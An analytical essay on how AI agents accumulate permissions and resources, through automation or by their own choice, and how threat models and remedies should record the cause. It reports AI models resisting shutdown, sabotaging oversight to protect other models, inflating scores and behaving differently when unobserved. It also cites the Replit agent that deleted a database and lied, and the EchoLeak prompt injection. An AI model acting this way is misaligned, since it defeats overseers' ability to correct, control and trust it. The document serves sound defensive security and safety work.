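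Some models do seem to resist shutdown even when clearly told to allow it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one of Palisade's stricter prompts was hard to misread, since it said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Stricter prompts reduced resistance in most cases, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%.

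Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own prompts, so the exact wording matters a great deal. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which used Palisade's code, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. The true rate with the latter prompts could still be as high as about 3%.

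Later evidence is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study which found that earlier cases of scheming for self-preservation depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. But researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz left that language out and still found models protecting other models. They gave each of seven models a job that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven tried to prevent the shutdown at significant rates, some by inflating the other model's test scores or copying its files to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused.

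One comparison in that study resembles the switch-off test, with another model in place of the automation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when it knew of another model, and in 1% when it didn't. Knowing about the other model clearly made a difference, but the comparison can't show why. The researchers list role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models as possible explanations. The models had learned about their relationship with the other model from documents in the test, which may have suggested a story about loyalty as effectively as an instruction would.

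### Where the tests can mislead

An agent's written reasoning can reveal its motives, but it can also mislead, so reading it doesn't replace the experiments. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, the models wrote their reasoning on a scratch pad that they believed nobody would monitor, and some of it described plans to protect the other model. Gemini 3 Pro also invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and someone who read only those reasons might have taken the false marks for honest mistakes. Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and changed scores only when they thought they were unobserved, which would defeat any test that the agent recognises.

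Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that an agent knew what would happen than that it didn't. If the coding agent writes that two hundred tests will make the autoscaler rent more machines, it very probably knew they would. If it doesn't mention the autoscaler, it may not have known, or it may have left the point out. Someone also has to interpret the text. Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify Gemini's own reasoning and had people check a sample. That check was sensible, because SysAdmin's AI judge made mistakes that human reviewers caught.

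An agent can also knowingly benefit from automation it didn't start. Suppose an on-call agent notices that a faulty retry setting keeps bringing the claims service more machines. It could fix the setting but leaves it alone because the machines are useful. A script that doesn't check retry settings would end up with the same machines, so the script test would classify the gain as environment-driven. If the script repaired known faults, it wouldn't gain those machines, and the comparison would reveal the agent's choice. The result therefore depends on what the researchers think a reasonable replacement would have done.

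The definition of intention has a similar gap. If automation gives the claims agent the Editor role and the agent notes that the role might be useful later, the agent didn't intend the gain, which would have happened anyway. But it can then choose whether to keep the role. Researchers could test that choice by giving the agent some surplus permissions that could help with later tasks and some that couldn't, telling it to give up any access it doesn't need, and providing an easy way to do so. An agent that returns neither kind may have overlooked the instruction. If it repeatedly returns the useless permissions and keeps the surplus ones that could help later, it is probably keeping that access deliberately, even though it did nothing to get it.

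## How threat models should treat the two kinds of escalation

Suppose a company has replaced the model in its claims reader with a fixed script and found that the claims reader still gets the Editor role. The company still has to decide what to write in its threat model, which usually lists what to protect, who or what could harm it, how, how badly, and which defences exist. One entry might describe a fraudster who hides an instruction in an uploaded claim to try to make the model approve a payment. The company could then screen uploads for instructions or have a person confirm large payments.

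Security engineers developed threat models to defend software against intruders, so most entries start with somebody who wants to do harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an adversary by position (such as an outsider or a legitimate user), knowledge of the system, goal and persistence. Nobody was trying to get the Editor role for the claims reader, so an entry for that gain would leave all four fields empty.

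### How current frameworks treat cause and intent

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The list was still current in early December 2026. Three of its categories cover parts of privilege accumulation.

*Identity and privilege abuse* concerns agents that inherit more authority than they should. In the talk *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then gets that agent to delete a private repository. The harm depends on an attacker, although the leak does not. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines the category more broadly, to include permissions that someone quietly expanded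 or left in place too long, even if nobody has broken in. That definition would cover privilege creep, but it is a vendor's interpretation.

*Cascading failures* are faults that spread from one agent to others. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting systems down. The false alert could be the agent's own error or planted by an attacker. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a vendor's training course, distinguishes the category by how a fault spreads rather than where it came from. According to SC Media, OWASP lists feedback loops that trigger repeated unsafe actions as a symptom, so a retry storm among agents would qualify.

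*Rogue agents* are agents that depart from their purpose. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) associates them with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". But an attacker's instructions can also start this departure, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says the category depends on how the agent acts afterwards. OWASP's example is an agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a live database. According to the company's chief executive, the agent then lied about what it had done. It did serious damage but gained no access or resources.

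None of these categories separates gains an agent chose from gains that would have happened anyway. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the list, they named real incidents for six of the ten categories, but none for privilege abuse or cascading failures, the two closest to environment-driven escalation. Gains that attract little attention rarely lead to a public report, so the lack of named incidents is weak evidence that such gains are rare.

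Another OWASP list, for applications built on language models, deliberately defines one risk without regard to cause. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and traces it to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy. In one example, an agent can still use a tool that developers tried and abandoned, which is privilege creep. OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in September, in the first edition for which it compared experts' rankings with a large set of real incidents.

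The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, classifies each risk by whether a human, an AI or something else caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The claims reader's new role is an unintended outcome after deployment, and its cause is either "human", for the engineer who left the default in place, or "other". If an agent takes administrator rights in order to use them, the cause is "AI" and the outcome is intended. Joint escalation fits badly because each risk gets only one cause. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that many of the repository's more than 1,600 risks don't fit cleanly into a single category.

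The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to separating the two kinds. Developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking as a possible cause. Its separate list of risk sources distinguishes a model's propensities, including power-seeking, from its "affordances", which include access to tools and computing power, and the level of human oversight. This distinction would make the Editor role an affordance and a habit of taking such roles a propensity.

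However, the code's duties fall on the company that develops the model, while the claims reader's role came from the account of a company that only uses a model. The developer may never learn about that role, and the company using the model may never have read the code.

### Capability creep without an attacker

Chu's survey includes a category, *capability creep*, that almost matches privilege accumulation. An agent accumulates permissions or access over a series of tool calls, beyond what any single task requires. A small initial permission can grow into full control of a system even though every step was authorised. The definition doesn't require an attacker, but Chu classes capability creep as an attack and assigns it an adversary, either an outsider or a legitimate user with limited access, who wants to alter the agent's behaviour.

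The survey is right that checking each call separately can miss the problem. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customers' claims and write to a folder it shares with a repair company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send every claim to the repair company. Chu calls this *semantic privilege escalation*, meaning that the combined effect of several authorised actions goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise.

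Treating all capability creep as an attack could lead engineers to the wrong remedy. Chu traces nearly all attacks on an agent's tools to one flaw: the agent trusts the text its tools return as if it came from its user. Marking this text as untrusted would help if a malicious web page contained instructions to collect permissions, but it wouldn't stop the agent from gaining permissions through a default role or an approval that a user saved earlier.

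Chu also classifies capability creep as happening within one session, but saved approvals last until someone deletes them. The survey's "drift" class, for harm that builds up without any planted instruction, seems a better fit, although Chu defines drift by changes in behaviour, not permissions. Chu says that detecting drift would require monitoring across hundreds of sessions. None of the defences in the survey's 116 papers covers drift in the layer where agents use tools. This gap may be smaller in practice, because Chu alone classified the papers and left out most industry work.

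The security company Trend Micro says that accidental risks often come from a weakness rather than a known attack technique. A company that builds its threat model from a catalogue of attacks can therefore miss privilege accumulation, even when the catalogue includes a very similar attack.

### Reasons to separate the two kinds

The two kinds of escalation need different remedies. Retraining the model in the claims reader wouldn't change the account that new machines use. A model that edits permission files whenever it can would keep that tendency even if the default account were narrower. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause for much the same reason, to find where an intervention would work best.

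Counting the two kinds of escalation together also distorts estimates of power-seeking. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 agents and finds that 100 have access they don't need. Of these, 80 got it from default roles, and the other 20 chose to take more than their tasks required. An auditor who treats all surplus access as power-seeking reports a rate of 10%, when the true rate is 2%. If the company then fixes its default roles, the reported rate falls to 2%, and someone could easily mistake the drop for an effect of the model's latest round of training.

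An auditor can also undercount. Suppose 15 of the 20 agents got their access by changing a setting, after which a deployment tool granted the role. The tool is listed in the logs as the requester, so an auditor who relies on them counts only the other five agents and reports 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

Automation that grants broad permissions can completely hide an agent's tendency to seek them. An agent that already has the Editor role has no need to ask for it, so a test in that account would find no requests, even if the agent would make them elsewhere. SysAdmin has this limitation, but Azarm and colleagues avoided the opposite error of mistaking automatic grants for seeking. They had their AI judge look at the commands each model issued as well as what it had at the end.

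### Reasons to keep them together

The main objection is that both kinds of escalation can cause the same harm. An intruder who takes over the claims reader can use its Editor role to delete the company's files, however the reader got that role. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, commenting on OWASP's new ranking, says the work is to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. If a team spends a week investigating where a role came from before removing it, the role stays in place for that week.

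This is a good reason to rate the severity of a gain without considering its cause, and to remove dangerous access before investigating. The company still needs to know the cause, because it determines whether the access will come back. If the default account supplied the role, the next new machine will have it too.

A second difficulty is that the most serious cases may be joint. The Kiro outage apparently needed both a broad role and an agent's decision to delete the environment. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems by getting around controls that turned out to be too weak. If most serious cases look like this, a form with two boxes would make engineers record only one of the two causes. The available evidence can't show what share of cases is joint, but the form should still have a separate label for joint escalation, and each joint entry should describe both contributions. In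 a joint case, the company can prevent a repeat by removing either one, so it can start with whichever is easier to change.

A company that sells an AI agent benefits if people blame the surrounding infrastructure, as Amazon did when it attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role. A cloud provider with broad default roles has an incentive to blame the agent or the customer. Some companies sell both agents and cloud services, and can choose whichever explanation harms them less.

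Dropping the distinction wouldn't remove these incentives, because companies would still offer explanations after an incident, and there would be no agreed way to check them. Requiring evidence for the label would be better. Until someone has compared the agent with a script and run the agent with the automation off, the entry should be marked "unresolved", and the company should apply the remedies for both kinds. Calling a gain environment-driven also shouldn't excuse the person who chose the default role or anyone who could have changed it.

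A small team may not have time for all these comparisons. It could make them only for gains whose misuse would do serious damage, such as the right to change roles, and mark lesser gains, such as a few surplus machines, as unresolved.

### Three views of the catastrophic risk

People who accept the distinction can still disagree about how much environment-driven escalation matters for the largest risks from AI.

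#### Automation causes only outages and bills

On this view, a catastrophe would require something that plans how to use its power and resists attempts to take it away, and a retry storm does neither. The evidence on resources mostly supports this. The runaway program at Milkie Way, for example, did nothing to keep its machines. In the large AWS failures, automation usually left services with less usable capacity, and engineers always stopped it eventually.

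Automation can sometimes undo engineers' attempts to limit it, as when Puppet restarted the autoscaler that Reddit's engineers had turned off. An engineer can stop this by editing the right file, whereas a planning agent might look for another way to keep what it had gained. An outage can also be a disaster in its own right if a hospital or an emergency line depends on the service.

The public record is also less informative about surplus permissions, which rarely cause an incident until something uses them.

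#### Automation supplies access that something else uses

Automation may already have provided much of the resources and permissions that an intruder or an agent with bad goals would need. This view has the best support from actual incidents, such as the theft of an agency's access key that worked for every AI model by default. Sotiropoulos describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data using the victim's permissions. Tests also show that agents with no hostile instructions often turn to unnecessarily powerful tools when their ordinary ones fail.

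The risk depends heavily on how long the access lasts. Suppose an intruder controls the claims reader for one randomly chosen day in a year. The intruder is certain to have the Editor role if the reader holds it all year, but the chance falls to 30/365, or about 8%, if the role expires after 30 days and nobody renews it. An intruder who stays for months would have a better chance, as would an agent that can wait for a useful permission to arrive.

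The known cases are far from catastrophic, and in none of them did an AI system with goals of its own exploit a role that automation had given it by accident. To get from a stolen key to a global disaster, one still has to assume either that the arguments about instrumental convergence are right or that an intruder has very large ambitions. But each component is real, and companies can reduce the surplus access without settling those arguments.

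#### People lose control through structure

A third group of researchers argues that people could lose control without any agent seeking to take it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm. They suggest that asking why a slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. They propose a *structural* perspective, which means asking how technology changes the incentives and pressures that people act under.

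Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how this could end in catastrophe. Companies automate their management to avoid losing business to competitors that do. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and their production eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it would continue if different agents took over the same positions. The same property defines environment-driven escalation, though Critch's scenario is on a much larger scale.

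*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why people might be unable to correct the process. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them, and people have less leverage to demand changes. This can happen without any AI system planning it or disobeying its owner.

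Azarm and colleagues disagree on this last point, writing that loss of control requires AI systems with both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. On the structural view, ordinary competition could lead to loss of control even if capable systems lacked that propensity.

Cloud incidents are small-scale evidence for the mechanism. In one, the gaming platform's cluster manager prolonged an overload while working to keep enough servers running. But in all of these incidents, engineers outside the loop wanted to stop it and had the authority to do so, and their companies were losing money while it ran. In the scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, the people who could stop the process either depend on it or would fall behind their competitors if they tried.

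Data on permissions come somewhat closer to this. Claude Code users who saved broad approvals gave up some oversight in small steps that each made their work easier. But Anthropic was still able to change the default mode, so people still had some control over the trend.

Such a process would be harder to stop if it spanned several companies, because no engineer would have authority over the whole loop. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that failures can emerge when one organisation's agents interact with those of its suppliers and customers. This makes the structural view plausible, but an economy is vastly larger than a cloud account, and incident reports can't show that the same dynamics would continue at that scale. A single company's threat model is also a poor place to address the problem, since most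 remedies would need governments or agreements between competitors.

### A threat-model entry that records the cause

For a company that runs AI agents, the view that automation supplies access for others to use is therefore the most practical starting point. An entry based on it should cover one gain at a time and have five fields:

- **Initiator:** the event that set the gain in motion, such as a customer's upload or an agent's command.
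- **Authority used:** the permission that allowed the gain, and who holds it.
- **Amplifying loop:** any process that makes the gain larger or repeats it.
- **Stopping condition:** the limit that would end the growth if nobody stepped in.
- **Response to removal:** what happens after someone takes the gain away.

The table fills these in for two gains by the claims reader. One is the Editor role that came with its new machines. The other comes from the earlier example, where an on-call agent raised the maximum number of copies from 50 to 500 to clear a queue.

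| Field | Editor role on new machines | Growth from 50 to 500 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | A customer's upload filled the queue | The on-call agent raised the maximum after an alert, and a retry storm came later |
| Authority used | The autoscaler's right to create machines, and the default account's Editor role | The agent's standing permission to change limits, and the autoscaler's right to start copies |
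| Amplifying loop | Each new machine gets the same account | Retries raise the measured load, and the autoscaler adds copies |
| Stopping condition | A limit on machines, but none on what the role allows | The new maximum of 500, or the account's quota if that is lower |
| Response to removal | New machines bring the role back until someone changes the account or its role | Copies return in the next storm unless someone lowers the maximum, and the agent might raise it again |
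| Label | Environment-driven | Joint |

The label comes last because it depends on the other fields and the comparison runs. Severity belongs in a separate column so that nobody can lower it by arguing about the cause.

Response to removal is often the easiest field to test. In the second case, an engineer could set the maximum back to 50 in a test copy of the system and trigger the same alert. If the agent leaves the limit alone, the company mainly has to worry about the earlier change. If it raises the limit again, it may just be following its instructions for dealing with long queues. If the engineer then tells it that 50 is a firm limit and it still finds a way to run more than 50 copies, that is much stronger evidence of power-seeking, and the company should restrict the agent before investigating further.

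### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or autoscalers add surplus machines | Quotas, and limits on how fast a system can grow | Says nothing about what each machine may do |
| Default roles, error fixes and saved approvals leave permissions in place | Narrow defaults and grants that expire | People may renew grants without looking at them |
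| Agents share or inherit credentials | A separate identity for each agent, with tokens that work for only one job | Shows who acted but doesn't make the role narrower |
| An agent chooses more access than its task needs | Training, propensity tests, and permission checks outside the model | Tests may miss the situations that matter |
| An agent's choices and automation combine | Limits that the agent can't edit, plus remedies for each contribution | The limits may also block a repair during an emergency |

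OWASP says that limiting the rate of an agent's actions can't prevent excessive agency, but gives people time to notice before the damage becomes serious. Limiting how fast a fleet adds machines has the same effect. The fleet that doubled every ten minutes in the earlier example reached its quota of 1,000 in 66 minutes. If it could add at most 20 machines every ten minutes, it would take more than eight hours. That would give an operator who is watching plenty of time to respond, but if the operator noticed only after a day, the limit would have saved just 14% of the machine-hours.

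Giving each agent its own identity helps with every kind of escalation, because without separate identities a company may not know which remedy it needs. Snyk says an agent with no identity of its own works in an "attribution gap". Trent (2026) reports in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that in May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries also issued guidance telling organisations to treat each agent as a distinct identity. Tokens that work for only one job add further protection by limiting what an agent can do with them. In Sotiropoulos's example of the leaked GitHub token, the less privileged agent couldn't have used such a token to delete the repository.

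Training addresses an agent's choices directly, but in ToolPrivBench it reduced over-privileged choices without eliminating them, so companies can't rely on it alone. OWASP advises them to check permissions in the systems an agent calls, rather than letting the model decide what it may do. These checks also work against an intruder who has taken over a well-trained agent.

Propensity tests should include runs in which the agent starts with only the access its task needs, so that surplus permissions can't hide a tendency to seek more. Other runs should use the roles and tools the agent will have in practice, including any surplus the company hasn't yet removed, because an agent that never asks for the Editor role may still use it badly when automation provides it.
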